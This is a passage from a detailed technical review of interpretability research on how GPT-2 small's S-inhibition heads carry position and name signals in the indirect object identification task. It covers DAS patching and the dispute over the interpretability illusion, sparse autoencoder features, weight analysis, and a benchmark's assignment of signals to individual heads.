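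Makelov and colleagues also used DAS on the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, where they did not expect to find the position signal. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP in the task. Each layer of GPT-2 has an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. The MLP expands the vector to 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to 768 numbers with a matrix W_out.

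DAS nevertheless found a direction in its hidden units, v_MLP, with an FLDD of 46.7%. A toy network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. For an input x, the hidden units have the values (x, 0, x). The output ignores the first unit and adds twice the second to the third, so it equals x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third unit transmits the input. Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units equally:

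1. Without the patch, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.
2. The source and destination differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second. The patch spreads this difference over both and adds 2 to each.
3. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is now what the source would have produced, although the third unit has not changed. The patch activates a normally inactive unit using variation in a unit that has no effect on the output. Optimisation tends to find such directions because the first term of ½(|Δ||g| + Δ·g) is positive even when Δ and g are perpendicular and the full patch does nothing.

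In the MLP, any hidden direction that W_out maps to zero is causally disconnected. These directions form a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, out of 3,072. Makelov and colleagues split v_MLP into a disconnected part and a remainder that can affect the output, then patched each separately.

| Patch in the layer 8 MLP at END | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
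| v_MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| v_MLP without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |

The two parts have similar lengths, 0.65 for the disconnected part and 0.75 for the remainder, but the disconnected part distinguishes ABBA from BABA prompts much more clearly. The MLP's output along v_grad hardly depends on name order in unpatched runs, but depends on it strongly after the patch. Replacing the whole layer slightly helps the model give the right answer, which would be surprising if the layer carried a substantial position signal.

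The team also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones of a similar scale, trained a direction in the random layer's hidden units, and added the resulting change in output to the real layer's output. This direction lowered the logit difference more than v_MLP did. Finding a patchable direction in this location is therefore poor evidence that the trained MLP computes or transmits name order. Any layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers receives the position signal in its input, which may be enough for such a direction to exist.

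### One hundred dimensions

Makelov and colleagues also trained 100-dimensional subspaces, because a single direction might miss a signal spread over more dimensions. In the residual stream, FLDD rose to 190% and interchange accuracy to 89%. In the MLP they rose to 62% and 13%.

To test for the toy network's mechanism, they split each of the 100 basis vectors into a part that could affect later computation and a part that could not. They then patched the 200-dimensional space spanned by these parts. The two parts of each vector can then change independently, so variation in a disconnected direction can no longer activate a dormant one. FLDD stayed at 200% in the residual stream, where the split used the query matrix of name mover 9.9, but fell to 17% in the MLP.

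The 190% effect is close to the 189% calculated from the 2022 figures for inverting both signals (from 3.55 to −3.16), even though the repeated name is the same in both prompts of each pair. It is also far above the 123.6% for the full residual stream. The subspace probably captures the prompt differences that favour S and leaves out those that favour IO. The larger effect is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses many dimensions to represent name order.

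### The dispute over the "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Several researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that such directions reflect how networks distribute information across units. Activations vary naturally with the input, and that variation need not avoid directions that the next layer ignores. A useful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part.

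Wu and colleagues support this with the toy network. Its third unit transmits the input, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass any sensible test. But part of that direction is disconnected, because some combinations of the second and third units cancel in the output. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the faithful direction looks illusory by this test.

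The 20% depends on using a remaining vector whose squared length is 0.2, although the patch formula requires a vector of length 1. According to a footnote in the reply, the original code rescales the parts to length 1, and this makes the discrepancy larger. In this example, rescaling makes it smaller. Along the rescaled vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, the same patch changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, so the whole effect survives.

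But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. The toy network has only one output, so every direction that can affect it has a connected part along (0, 2, 1). The test therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, which supports the reply's broader warning against relying on the decomposition. For the layer 8 MLP, the −8% for the whole layer and the random-weights experiment are stronger evidence because neither depends on the decomposition.

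The two groups also disagree about which measure to use. Wu and colleagues judge a direction by interchange accuracy and interpret the MLP's 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They compare this with accuracies of around 85% in their earlier study of the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component can matter even if it doesn't flip the answer on its own. Three components that each lowered the logit difference by about half its original size would together reverse it.

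A deeper disagreement concerns what counts as the true explanation. The MLP might contain two real position signals that normally cancel, in which case a patch along v_MLP would disturb one and expose the other. Makelov and colleagues accept that they cannot strictly rule this out, and they show that rotating the toy network's hidden units makes the illusory direction play the faithful role. They still think cancellation is unlikely, because it would have to be almost exact and because random weights produce the same result. Under either interpretation, the MLP is not a net source of the position signal. v_resid also does well on interchange accuracy, the measure preferred in the reply, with a score of 74.8%.

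### Algorithmic cores in 2026

A more recent method, from *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026), also finds a very small subspace at END. Schiffman looked for subspaces that are sufficient for a task and whose removal disrupts it. The method favours directions along which activations vary and to which the output is sensitive, the same two properties that make a patch work. Schiffman measures performance by AUC, which is 1 when the model's preferences separate the two possible answers perfectly, 0.5 at chance and 0 when the preferences are fully reversed.

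In GPT-2 small, the method selected S2 after the sixth layer and END after the ninth. These layers are counted from one, so the END location is the point after layer 8 where v_resid lies. The smallest pair of subspaces that met all the criteria had 14 dimensions at S2 and two at END. Reflecting the activation at END through the two-dimensional subspace reversed most answers, with an AUC of 0.064 on new sentences with new names and 0.037 on the templates from Wang and colleagues.

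This is compatible with a position direction but does not confirm one. Schiffman does not compare the core with v_resid or v_grad, so their overlap is unknown. In a separate analysis of END alone, a near-complete reversal required seven dimensions. Flipping only the leading direction gave a partial reversal, with an AUC of 0.36 in GPT-2 small.

The prompts used for the two-site cores do not separate name from position either. The prompts in each pair have the same opening and differ only in which name is repeated, as in "Mary and John … John" and "Mary and John … Mary", so the repeated name and its position change together. The core could therefore carry the position signal, the token signal or both. A pure token signal is less plausible because the core works with 40 new names, and a separate code for each name would be hard to fit in its two dimensions. But removing the END core alone still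 left an AUC of 0.83, so the model has other information that favours the right answer.

Schiffman came closer to separating the signals by dividing the change needed in the S2 core into a fixed part, which is the same for all names apart from its sign, and the difference between the two names. Adding both parts reversed the answer in all six models tested, with AUCs below 0.03. Neither part reliably reversed it alone, with AUCs across the models of 0.45 to 1 for the fixed part and 0.31 to 0.98 for the name difference. Both parts therefore matter at S2, where the S-inhibition heads read their input, but the test does not measure how much of each part the heads copy to END.

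## What "position" means and where the two signals come from

Neither the 2022 patches nor the position direction shows which property of S1's place the heads transmit. Wang and colleagues called this question one of the most interesting directions for further work.

### Four readings of the position signal

The S-inhibition heads could transmit any of four properties of S1:

- its index, counted from the start of the prompt
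- its distance from S2, counted backwards
- its rank, as the first or second name
- its side of the word "and".

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", S1 is the fourth token, six tokens before S2. It is also the second name in the sentence and comes after "and". Swapping the two opening names makes S1 the second token, eight tokens before S2, and the first of the names, before "and".

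Separating the readings takes pairs of prompts that differ in one property and agree in the other three. Take this source prompt:

"When Mary and John met friends at the store, John gave a drink to"

Here S1 is the fourth token and the second name. It comes directly after "and" and seven tokens before S2. Suppose we patch the output of all four S-inhibition heads from this source into each destination in the table, where "Mary" is always the right answer.

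| Property that differs | Destination prompt | Source value | Destination value | Word that the patched signal would steer away from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Today, when Mary and John met friends at the store, John gave a drink to | Fourth token | Sixth token | Mary |
| Distance | When Mary and John met friends there, John gave a drink to | Seven tokens | Five tokens | Mary |
| Rank | When friends and John met Mary at the store, John gave a drink to | Second name | First name | Mary |
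| Side of "and" | When Mary met John and friends at the store, John gave a drink to | After | Before | friends |

The last column assumes that the heads transmit the property in that row. If they transmit one of the other three properties, the patched signal still steers away from "John", and the logit difference should barely change. In the last row, a signal for the side of "and" would steer away from "friends", so it would stop helping the model choose the right name without favouring the wrong one. These prompts are only illustrations. The last two rows also change the grammar, so a researcher would first have to check that GPT-2 small solves them without a patch.

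The 15 templates from 2022 also allow a test of distance. In "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a ring to", S1 is eight tokens before S2. The distance is the same in "When Mary and John got a ring at the store, John decided to give it to", but S1 is now the second name and comes after "and". Patching the four heads from the first prompt into the second should leave the answer unchanged if they transmit distance, and favour the wrong name if they transmit rank or the side of "and". Wang and colleagues made their source prompts by editing the names within a sentence, so they never patched across such a pair.

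The 2023 test patches don't distinguish between these readings either, because both prompts in a pair came from the same template, where the order of the names determines S1's distance from S2. A direction that encoded distance could therefore have passed the test just as well as one that encoded rank.

### The longer-prefix test and the relative pointer

In 2022, Wang and colleagues separated index from the rest by patching in the S-inhibition heads' output from prompts with longer prefixes, keeping the distance between S1 and S2 constant. The mean logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after. If the heads had transmitted S1's index, the patched output would have pointed to the wrong token, and the logit difference should have changed.

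The result is evidence against only the index reading. Adding words at the start of a prompt doesn't change the distance, the rank or the side of "and", so the readings based on these three all predict the same outcome.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless expected most of the signal to be about distance, partly because earlier research had observed similar arithmetic on positions. They later told a reader that the signal was a relative pointer from S2 to S1, computed from the difference between their positions. They said they had little evidence for this, and the evidence they cited was the longer-prefix test.

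A relative pointer would also be awkward to use. The name movers act at END, and the number of tokens from S2 to END varies between templates, from two in "John said to" to six in "John decided to give a ring to". "Eight tokens before S2" therefore locates S1 only if the name movers can also work out where S2 is. They wouldn't need S2's location to use rank or the side of "and". A pointer is still possible, because the S-inhibition heads attend to S2 and could transmit its location too.

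### The earlier heads that supply the position signal

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads to find which earlier heads carry information to S2 about S1's place. Patching the values had the largest effect, and patching the queries had no significant effect. Earlier heads therefore mainly change what the S-inhibition heads copy from S2.

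Two duplicate token heads and two induction heads had a marked effect through the S-inhibition heads' values. S1's position determines where all four attend, so their output could contain that position.

Wang and colleagues then patched these heads with their outputs from prompts that had an altered position signal. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. If that percentage holds for the name swap, which lowered the logit difference by 4.54, the drop would be at least 4.0, enough to make the wrong name more probable on average. Nearly all of the position signal therefore seems to pass through the duplicate token and induction heads. They patched the two types of head together, so the result doesn't show how much of the signal each type carries.

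Some heads also act through the keys, which affect how strongly the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. Wang and colleagues found three such heads that help the right answer (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) and hypothesized that they amplify the position signal, but greater attention to S2 could strengthen the token signal just as well.

### A possible source for the token signal

When Wang and colleagues changed the repeated name but kept it in the same place, patching the duplicate token and induction heads lowered the logit difference by less than 8% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. But replacing the name signaled by the S-inhibition heads' output with an unrelated one lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Most of the token signal must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads by another route.

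The simplest candidate for the source of the name signal is a direct copy from S2. The token at S2 is "John", so the residual stream there contains the name from the start. The S-inhibition heads already attend to S2, so they could copy the name without help from any earlier head. On this account, only the position signal comes from around S1, reaching S2 through the duplicate token and induction heads. The copied name would not depend on the model having detected a repetition, although how strongly the heads attend to S2 might.

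The paper doesn't make clear what the 8% is a percentage of, and this affects how well it supports the claim. If it is a percentage of the drop from the same change of names in the S-inhibition heads (1.10 for random names), the earlier heads account for less than 0.09. If it is a percentage of the 4.54 drop from altering the position, they could account for up to 0.36, a third of the effect of random names, and might supply a sizeable minority of the token signal.

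Wang and colleagues did not test the direct copy. One test would be to change the name that S2's embedding contributes to the S-inhibition heads' values, while holding the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads fixed. This should change the token signal but not the position signal. Disabling the first layer's MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, so that MLP probably helps represent the name, and the test would have to let it respond to the new one. Schiffman's finding that the difference between the two names matters at S2 is compatible with a direct copy, but doesn't show which component put the name information there.

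### How induction heads could produce two values

An induction head's usual behavior suggests how it could signal position without measuring distance. When a token occurs for the second time, the head attends to the token that followed the first occurrence and raises that token's probability of coming next.

In all 15 templates, the word after S1 is "and" in BABA order, as in "John and Mary", but a verb in ABBA order ("went", "had", "were", "got" or "found"). An induction head at S2 would therefore promote "and" in BABA prompts and a verb in ABBA prompts.

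The "and" at S2 shows that S1 was the first of the two names, even though it is wrong as a prediction of the next word, since the sentence continues with "John gave". A later head only has to distinguish "and" from everything else, which works for any pair of names and any distance between S1 and S2. Wang and colleagues noted that the induction heads supply positional information here, which is not their usual function, but did not investigate how.

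Duplicate token heads attend to S1 itself, which limits what they can transmit. In GPT-2, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "John" can therefore contain information about "and" in "Mary and John", if an earlier head has copied that information there, but not in "John and Mary". Head 3.0 acts after previous token head 2.2, so it could pick up such a copy. Head 0.1 is in the first layer and reads only the original embeddings, so it could transmit S1's index but not which side of "and" S1 is on.

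### Features for names before and after "and"

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence for a signal based on "and". A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct each of a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and infer what each represents from the texts in which it is active.

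Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder for every attention layer of GPT-2 small. They replaced each layer's real attention output in turn with the autoencoder's reconstruction, to check whether it kept the information needed for IOI. The logit difference stayed close to normal for layers 1 to 6 but dropped noticeably for layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads. Their evidence about features therefore concerns the input to the S-inhibition heads, and they could not decompose the heads' output in the same way.

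Kissane and colleagues looked first at S2 in layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5. Hundreds of features were active there at least once. They set each feature to zero in turn, and this lowered the mean logit difference by more than 0.2 for only three of them. Two of these mattered most in BABA prompts and the third in ABBA prompts. Patching features only into the S-inhibition heads' values identified the same three, which links them to the route that Wang and colleagues traced.

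Kissane and colleagues inspected texts in which these features were active and interpreted the two BABA features as marking a repeated token that had earlier come before "and". The ABBA feature appeared to mark one that had earlier come after "and". They describe these inspections as shallow. In layer 6, which contains induction head 6.9, the most important features also marked repeated tokens that had come before "and".

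A feature in layer 3, where duplicate token head 3.0 acts, is harder to interpret because the paper describes it inconsistently. According to its label, "and" or "or" came after the earlier occurrence of a repeated token, but according to a note on the examples, it almost always came before, as in "and Dagger" and "or satellite". The examples are more convincing than the label, since a head that reads S1 gets no information about the word after it.

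### Testing the role of "and"

Based on the features, Kissane and colleagues proposed that the position signal depends only on whether S1 comes before or after "and". They tested this without autoencoders by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from altered prompts.

The first set of altered prompts had random names, filler text at the beginning and more filler between S1 and S2. This changed the names, S1's index and its distance from S2, but kept S1 on the same side of "and". The only change in the second set was from "and" to "alongside".

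Kissane and colleagues report the share of the logit difference that the model recovered, on a scale set by zeroing the outputs:

recovered share = (patched − zeroed) / (normal − zeroed)

Here "patched", "zeroed" and "normal" are mean logit differences. A share of 100% means the replacement did no damage, and 0% means it did as much damage as setting the outputs to zero. The share was 93% for the prompts with three changes but only 43% for the prompts with "alongside".

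The 93% is strong evidence that layers 5 and 6 do not signal position mainly by index or distance. It also fits a direct copy of the name from S2, since random names in these layers did little harm. But the patch left layers 0 and 3 unchanged, so the duplicate token heads there still supplied correct information about the original prompt, including any distance signal.

The three changes also preserved rank, because S1 stayed the first or second name. The "alongside" test checks whether the signal is based on rank. It replaces one word without changing the names' rank or order, so a signal based purely on rank should have recovered close to 100%. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the result rules out a general signal for the second name in the sentence.

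They repeated the test with five more replacements:

| Replacement for "and" | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| a comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

The mean over all six replacements is 42%, so "alongside" was not an unusual choice. "Plus", the closest to "and" in meaning, did the least damage. This suggests that the model responds to something broader than one token, such as whether S1 is the first or second member of a joined pair. The layer 3 feature was also active after "or" and "&", which supports that idea.

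"Solely" is therefore too strong for this evidence, because between 29% and 68% of the effect remained without the word "and". Some of that may come from other information in the two layers, such as the repetition of a name, and some from rank. Phrases like "Mary including John went" are also odd English, which may have reduced the effect by disturbing the attention outputs in ways unrelated to position. Testing "or", which joins two names as naturally as "and", would reduce that problem.

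Separate figures for BABA and ABBA prompts would also help, because the published shares are averages over both. Replacing "and" changes the token that induction heads read after S1 in BABA prompts, but in ABBA prompts that token is still a verb. If the induction heads supply the signal by reading that token, the replacement should do more damage in BABA prompts.

### From "and" to the name movers

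A signal that S1 stood before or after "and" helps only if the name movers can use it to choose between the names. Kissane and colleagues traced one route from the attention output of layer 5 at S2, through S-inhibition head 8.6, to name mover 9.9. They calculated the route's contribution to an attention score as

x_attn · W_OV · W_QK · x_residᵀ

Here x_attn is the layer 5 output, and W_OV is the matrix that head 8.6 applies to what it copies. W_QK combines the query and key matrices of the name mover, and x_resid is the residual stream at the second name in the opening clause. Writing both activations as sums of features turns the product into a table of how much each pair of features contributes to the score.

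Eight feature pairs explained 62% of the variance in the table's entries over 100 prompts. Each pair combined one of four layer 5 features, which mark repeated tokens that stood before or after "and", with one of two features at the second name, which mark names after "and". Entries that involved an autoencoder's reconstruction error explained about 15%.

The pairs lowered the second name's attention score in ABBA prompts, where that name is S1, and raised it in BABA prompts, where it is IO. Head 8.6 therefore works partly by drawing attention to IO in BABA prompts, despite the label "S-inhibition". Raising IO's score and lowering S1's have the same effect on the choice between the names, because only the gap between their scores matters.

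This also shows how one number could be enough. If the name movers respond only to whether a key belongs to the name after "and", a positive value increases their attention to that name and a negative value reduces it. However, the calculation covers only one route through one S-inhibition head and does not compare these features with the position direction from 2023.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar account in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, using autoencoders they had trained separately. They traced contributions through the model for one prompt in each order. In the BABA prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the second "John" activated an induction feature that promotes "and". At the final "to", another feature used this information to retrieve "Mary", the name after "and".

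The same kinds of heads took part in the ABBA prompt, but they used different features. The repeated "John" suppressed the feature that retrieves a name after "and", and the model instead retrieved "Mary" using a feature for the main person or object in a text. This agrees with Kissane and colleagues' claim that the repeated name reduces attention to the name after "and" in this order, but it also identifies a feature that favors "Mary". Ge and colleagues call their interpretation of the features non-rigorous, and two prompts cannot show how often the model uses either mechanism.

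## Which S-inhibition head carries which signal

The 2022 experiment patched heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, so it could not show what each head contributes. A 2025 benchmark assigns the position signal to the first three heads and the name signal to 8.10. But in the benchmark's own scores, 7.9 fits the name about as well as 8.10 does, and an earlier study of the model's weights also found a position signal in 8.10.

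### Writing a head's output as a sum

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, approximated the activations in the circuit as a mean plus three vectors:

activation ≈ mean + io(name of IO) + s(name of S) + pos(ABBA or BABA)

Makelov and colleagues computed the vectors separately for each of the 26 heads in the circuit, using 20,000 prompts. For example, s(John) for head 8.10 is the head's average output over all prompts that repeat "John", minus its average output over all prompts. The other name and the order vary independently of S in the dataset, so their effects cancel out.

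A clearly non-zero vector means a linear classifier could decode the attribute from the head's output. With unlimited data, the vectors for an attribute are all zero exactly when the best such classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value. But even if the attribute can be decoded, later heads may not use it.

To test use, the team edited one vector and left the others alone. Changing the order from ABBA to BABA, for instance, means computing

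edited activation = activation − pos(ABBA) + pos(BABA)

They made this edit in all four S-inhibition heads at once. For comparison, they replaced the same outputs with those from a real prompt that differed only in name order (the IO↔S1 flip from 2022). The two interventions led to the same top prediction in more than 80% of prompts. The edit adds the same vector to a head's output whatever the names are, so the position signal in these outputs must be largely independent of the names.

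The corresponding test for the name of S was less informative. Replacing the outputs with those from a prompt that repeats a different name usually left the model's prediction unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would also have scored well. In the 2022 patches, a wrong name alone lowered the logit difference too little to change most answers. The logit difference would have been a more sensitive measure than the top prediction.

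Makelov and colleagues also checked whether name and order combine by addition. They built a second set of vectors that gave each name a separate vector for each order, so the vector for "John, second" could be unrelated to the one for "John, first". The resulting reconstructions of the activations were almost identical to those from the additive version. Where a head represented both the name of S and the order, the difference between a name's two vectors also pointed in a similar direction to pos(ABBA) − pos(BABA). These results are better evidence for additive signals than the 2022 table, where only the row with random names could test additivity.

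### What the name movers read

The same decomposition works for attention scores. Writing the query and the key as sums of vectors splits a score into contributions from pairs of vectors. For name mover 10.0, all pairs contributed almost nothing except those that matched name with name or order with order.

The S-inhibition heads added both S and order information to the query of 10.0, but no significant information about IO. The query also contains the name of IO, which comes from the earlier name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and reduces attention to IO. Because 10.0 thus inhibits both names, the S-inhibition heads' token signal doesn't help it choose between them, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that it effectively relies on position alone. They found no such inhibition of IO in 9.6 and 9.9, so among the three name movers, the token signal should matter mainly in those two.

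When the team trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations, however, the features they could interpret in the name movers' queries seemed to concern only position. The autoencoders had missed a signal in head 10.0. Removing the S vectors from its queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5, but across a wide range of training settings the autoencoders found features for at most 22 of the 216 names in the S role. They found features for nearly every name in the IO role, whose vectors are slightly longer. When the team shrank the IO vectors, more S features appeared. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that a head lacks a signal.

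Among the S-inhibition heads, only 7.3 had a significant number of autoencoder features for the gender commonly associated with a name. Gender could serve as a crude token signal in a sentence about "Mary" and "John", where avoiding the man's name is enough, but it couldn't distinguish two women's names. The analysis shows that one can decode gender from 7.3, but it doesn't test whether the name movers use it.

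### A direction in 8.10 that selects by place

Merullo and colleagues approached the heads through their weights. The 64 components that they extracted from each S-inhibition head, one of which dominates the link to name mover 9.9, come from the singular value decomposition. It writes the matrix that a head applies to what it copies as

W_OV = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

For an input x, component i computes the number σ_i(x·u_i) and writes it along the direction v_i, so each component can transmit only one number.

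The composition score measures how strongly one matrix feeds into another. It is the size of their product divided by the product of their sizes, where "size" is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a single component, σ_i and u_i cancel, leaving

score_i = |v_iᵀW_QK| / |W_QK|

Here W_QK combines the name mover's query and key matrices. The score depends only on how well the name mover can read the direction v_i, not on how strongly the S-inhibition head writes along it or on what the number represents.

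Merullo and colleagues set the output of head 8.10 to various multiples of its main direction to find out what that direction represents. They ran 100 prompts in each name order and measured head 9.9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. Negative multiples raised this difference when S1 came first and lowered it when IO came first. Positive multiples did the opposite. Negative multiples therefore steer 9.9 away from the first name, and positive multiples steer it away from the second.

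The inserted vector comes from the weights, so it contains no information about the names in the prompt. The same value turned attention away from the first name whether that name was S or IO, so the direction selects by position. Random heads and components with low composition scores did not have this effect. In ordinary runs, the component's output falls on either side of zero, as a two-valued position signal would.

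The position signal can distinguish more than two positions. In a task where GPT-2 small must recall an item from a list, Merullo and colleagues report a three-dimensional subspace that indexes the items by position.

This is good evidence that 8.10 can signal position, but the head may also signal names through its other 63 components. The method is better suited to finding position than names, because name order fits into one number and can make a single component stand out. A code for a hundred or more names would probably be spread over many components, each with a modest score.

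### The benchmark's causal model

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. One of its tasks is to locate the position signal and the token signal separately in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. To define a correct answer, they turned the linear fit from 2022 into a causal model, a small set of variables and rules that predicts the result of each intervention.

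They repeated the 2022 patches on new prompts, with 43 templates and 166 first names divided among the training, validation and test sets. They left out the random names. Their fit was

logit difference ≈ 0.048 + 2.005·S_pos + 0.768·S_tok

S_pos and S_tok mean the same as in the 2022 fit. The position coefficient is 2.6 times the token coefficient, compared with 2.3 times in 2022, so the earlier result holds up well on a broader set of prompts.

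The benchmark uses three counterfactual prompts as sources for each destination prompt. For example, one destination prompt names Nick and John, in that order, and then has Nick offer someone a nail, so the answer is "John". The table gives the names in each source and the logit difference that the causal model predicts when a patch transfers only one of the two signals.

| Source | Names in the source | Token signal | Position signal | Prediction if only position transfers | Prediction if only the name transfers |
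|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IO↔S1 flip | John and Nick … Nick | Right | Wrong | −1.19 | 2.82 |
| IO↔S2 flip | Nick and John … John | Wrong | Wrong | −1.19 | 1.29 |
| Both flips | John and Nick … John | Wrong | Right | 2.82 | 1.29 |

A successful position patch must therefore change the answer with the first two sources and have no effect with the third. A name patch should have no effect with the first source and moderately lower the logit difference with the other two.

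The paper's appendix says the IO↔S2 flip changes the name but not the position. In the example prompts, this flip changes both, and the combined flip is the one that keeps the position. The error appears to be only in the description, because fitting results like those from 2022 with the appendix's labels would have given a position coefficient of about −0.1 instead of 2.005.

### Scores for each method

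The benchmark scores a method by the mean squared error between the predicted logit difference and the one GPT-2 small produces after the patch, so lower is better. Even a perfect method would not reach zero, because the causal model predicts the same value for every prompt with a given source, while real logit differences vary.

| Method | What it replaces | Error for position | Error for token |
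|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | The entire output of selected heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Mask | Selected coordinates of the heads' outputs | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask after principal component analysis | Selected principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| DAS | A trained 32-dimensional subspace | 2.20 | 2.08 |

Only the full-vector method assigns whole heads to a signal. Using it, Mueller and colleagues report that heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 carry the position signal and head 8.10 carries the name (token) signal. The other three methods can use part of a head's output for each signal, and all of them have lower errors than the full-vector method. With DAS, the error is 0.25 lower for position and 0.74 lower for the name.

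Some of that improvement is expected, since the other methods train on the causal model's predictions. But the test prompts use names and templates that do not occur in training, so memorising prompts can't explain the improvement. A larger gain for the name would make sense if the token signal shares its heads with the stronger position signal, because replacing a whole head to change the name would then also change the position. Replacing only a subspace can avoid some of that.

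### How the benchmark divided the heads

Mueller and colleagues found this division by a brute-force search, patching different subsets of the four heads and calculating the error for each variable. The best subset for position was heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, with an error of 2.45. The best for the name was head 7.9, with an error of 2.80, compared with 2.82 for head 8.10.

The published assignment makes sense if each head can serve only one variable, although the paper does not state this rule. The two errors for that assignment add up to 5.27. Swapping 7.9 and 8.10, so that 7.9 carries the name and 8.10 joins the position heads, gives 5.32. Every other division of the heads totals at least 6.28. The difference of 0.05 between the first two is too small to establish whether 7.9 or 8.10 carries the name, especially since the table gives no standard errors.

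Single heads such as head 8.10 may have low errors for the name partly because they transmit less of the position signal than larger subsets do. In the causal model, a wrong name lowers the logit difference by 1.54, while a wrong position lowers it by 4.01. A subset that transmits much of the position signal will have a high error for the name, even if it also transmits the name well. The subsets of three heads have errors for the name between 6.79 and 10.20.

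### Estimating each head's position effect

One can estimate how much position information each head transmits by comparing its errors for the two variables. For a given head and patching source, GPT-2 small's logit differences are the same for both variables, and only the causal model's predictions change. Subtracting one error from the other therefore removes the variation between prompts and leaves only the average effects.

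Let δ be the drop in the logit difference when a head's position signal is wrong, and τ the drop when its token signal is wrong. Suppose that the two effects add, that the three sources are equally common, and that the unpatched mean is 2.82. The mean logit differences after the patch are then 2.82 − δ for the first source, 2.82 − δ − τ for the second and 2.82 − τ for the third. Putting these into the two error formulas gives

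position error − token error = 9.15 − 4.32δ − 0.63τ

The difference depends mostly on δ. For head 8.10, the difference is 7.28 − 2.82 = 4.46, so δ is about 1.1 if the head transmits no name information. If the head carried the entire token signal (τ = 1.54), δ would still be about 0.9.

The table applies the calculation to every head, with τ set to zero.

| Head | Benchmark's assignment | Position error | Token error | Estimated position effect (δ) |
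|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | Position | 12.03 | 4.07 | 0.3 |
| 7.9 | Position | 7.90 | 2.80 | 0.9 |
| 8.6 | Position | 5.81 | 4.21 | 1.7 |
| 8.10 | Token | 7.28 | 2.82 | 1.1 |

The four estimates add up to 4.0, which matches the 4.01 the causal model predicts for all four heads together. The published errors did not guarantee this match, so it gives some support to the assumptions. The estimates are still calculated indirectly from rounded averages, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between heads mean little.

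On these estimates, 8.10 supplies between a fifth and just over a quarter of the position effect, about as much as 7.9 and considerably more than 7.3, both of which are labelled as position heads in the benchmark. 8.10 seems to transmit both signals, but the benchmark allows only one label per head. Its "token" label therefore does not conflict with the finding by Merullo and colleagues that the head's main direction selects by position.

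The evidence that it transmits the name is weaker. Its token error is 1.25 lower than that of 7.3, the head with the smallest position effect. Under the same assumptions, a head that signalled only position would have a token error less than 0.2 below that of 7.3. So 7.9 and 8.10 probably both transmit some of the name as well as position, unless patching them also makes the logit differences vary less between prompts, which the published errors can't rule out.

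### The four heads compared

Head 8.6 is the best candidate for a position head. It has the largest estimated position effect, and its main component stands out clearly in the weights. Kissane and colleagues also traced features for names before and after "and" through this head to name mover 9.9. This evidence doesn't rule out a token signal in 8.6, because the feature analysis covered only one route and the benchmark's token error for the head combines the effects of name and position.

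Head 7.3 contributes least by itself, both in the benchmark and in the earlier tests that removed its main component or restored it alone. It still improves the fit when combined with other heads. Adding it to 7.9 and 8.6 lowers the position error from 3.15 to 2.45, and adding it to 8.6 and 8.10 lowers the error from 3.00 to 2.52. This supports grouping it with the position heads, as the benchmark does, although its gender features suggest that its output also contains some information about names.

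The other two heads, 7.9 and 8.10, are hard to tell apart. Their token errors differ by 0.02, their position effects are similar, and the total error hardly changes when they swap roles. Restoring either one alone in the 2022 circuit also had a similar effect. Most likely, both transmit a mixture of name and position.

A more direct test would repeat the 2022 patches one head at a time and report the mean logit difference for each source. Patching a single head from "John and Nick … John", which has the wrong name in the right position, would measure that head's token effect without the calculation above. Holding the other three S-inhibition heads at their original outputs would keep a patch in layer 7 from also changing 8.6 and 8.10.

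## How the balance changes with the form of the prompt

In the 2022 experiment, the position signal was 2.3 times as strong as the token signal on average over many prompts. Prompts can differ in name order, wording, and how often each name occurs. Each of these differences could change the ratio between the signals, or change how the model produces them without changing the ratio.

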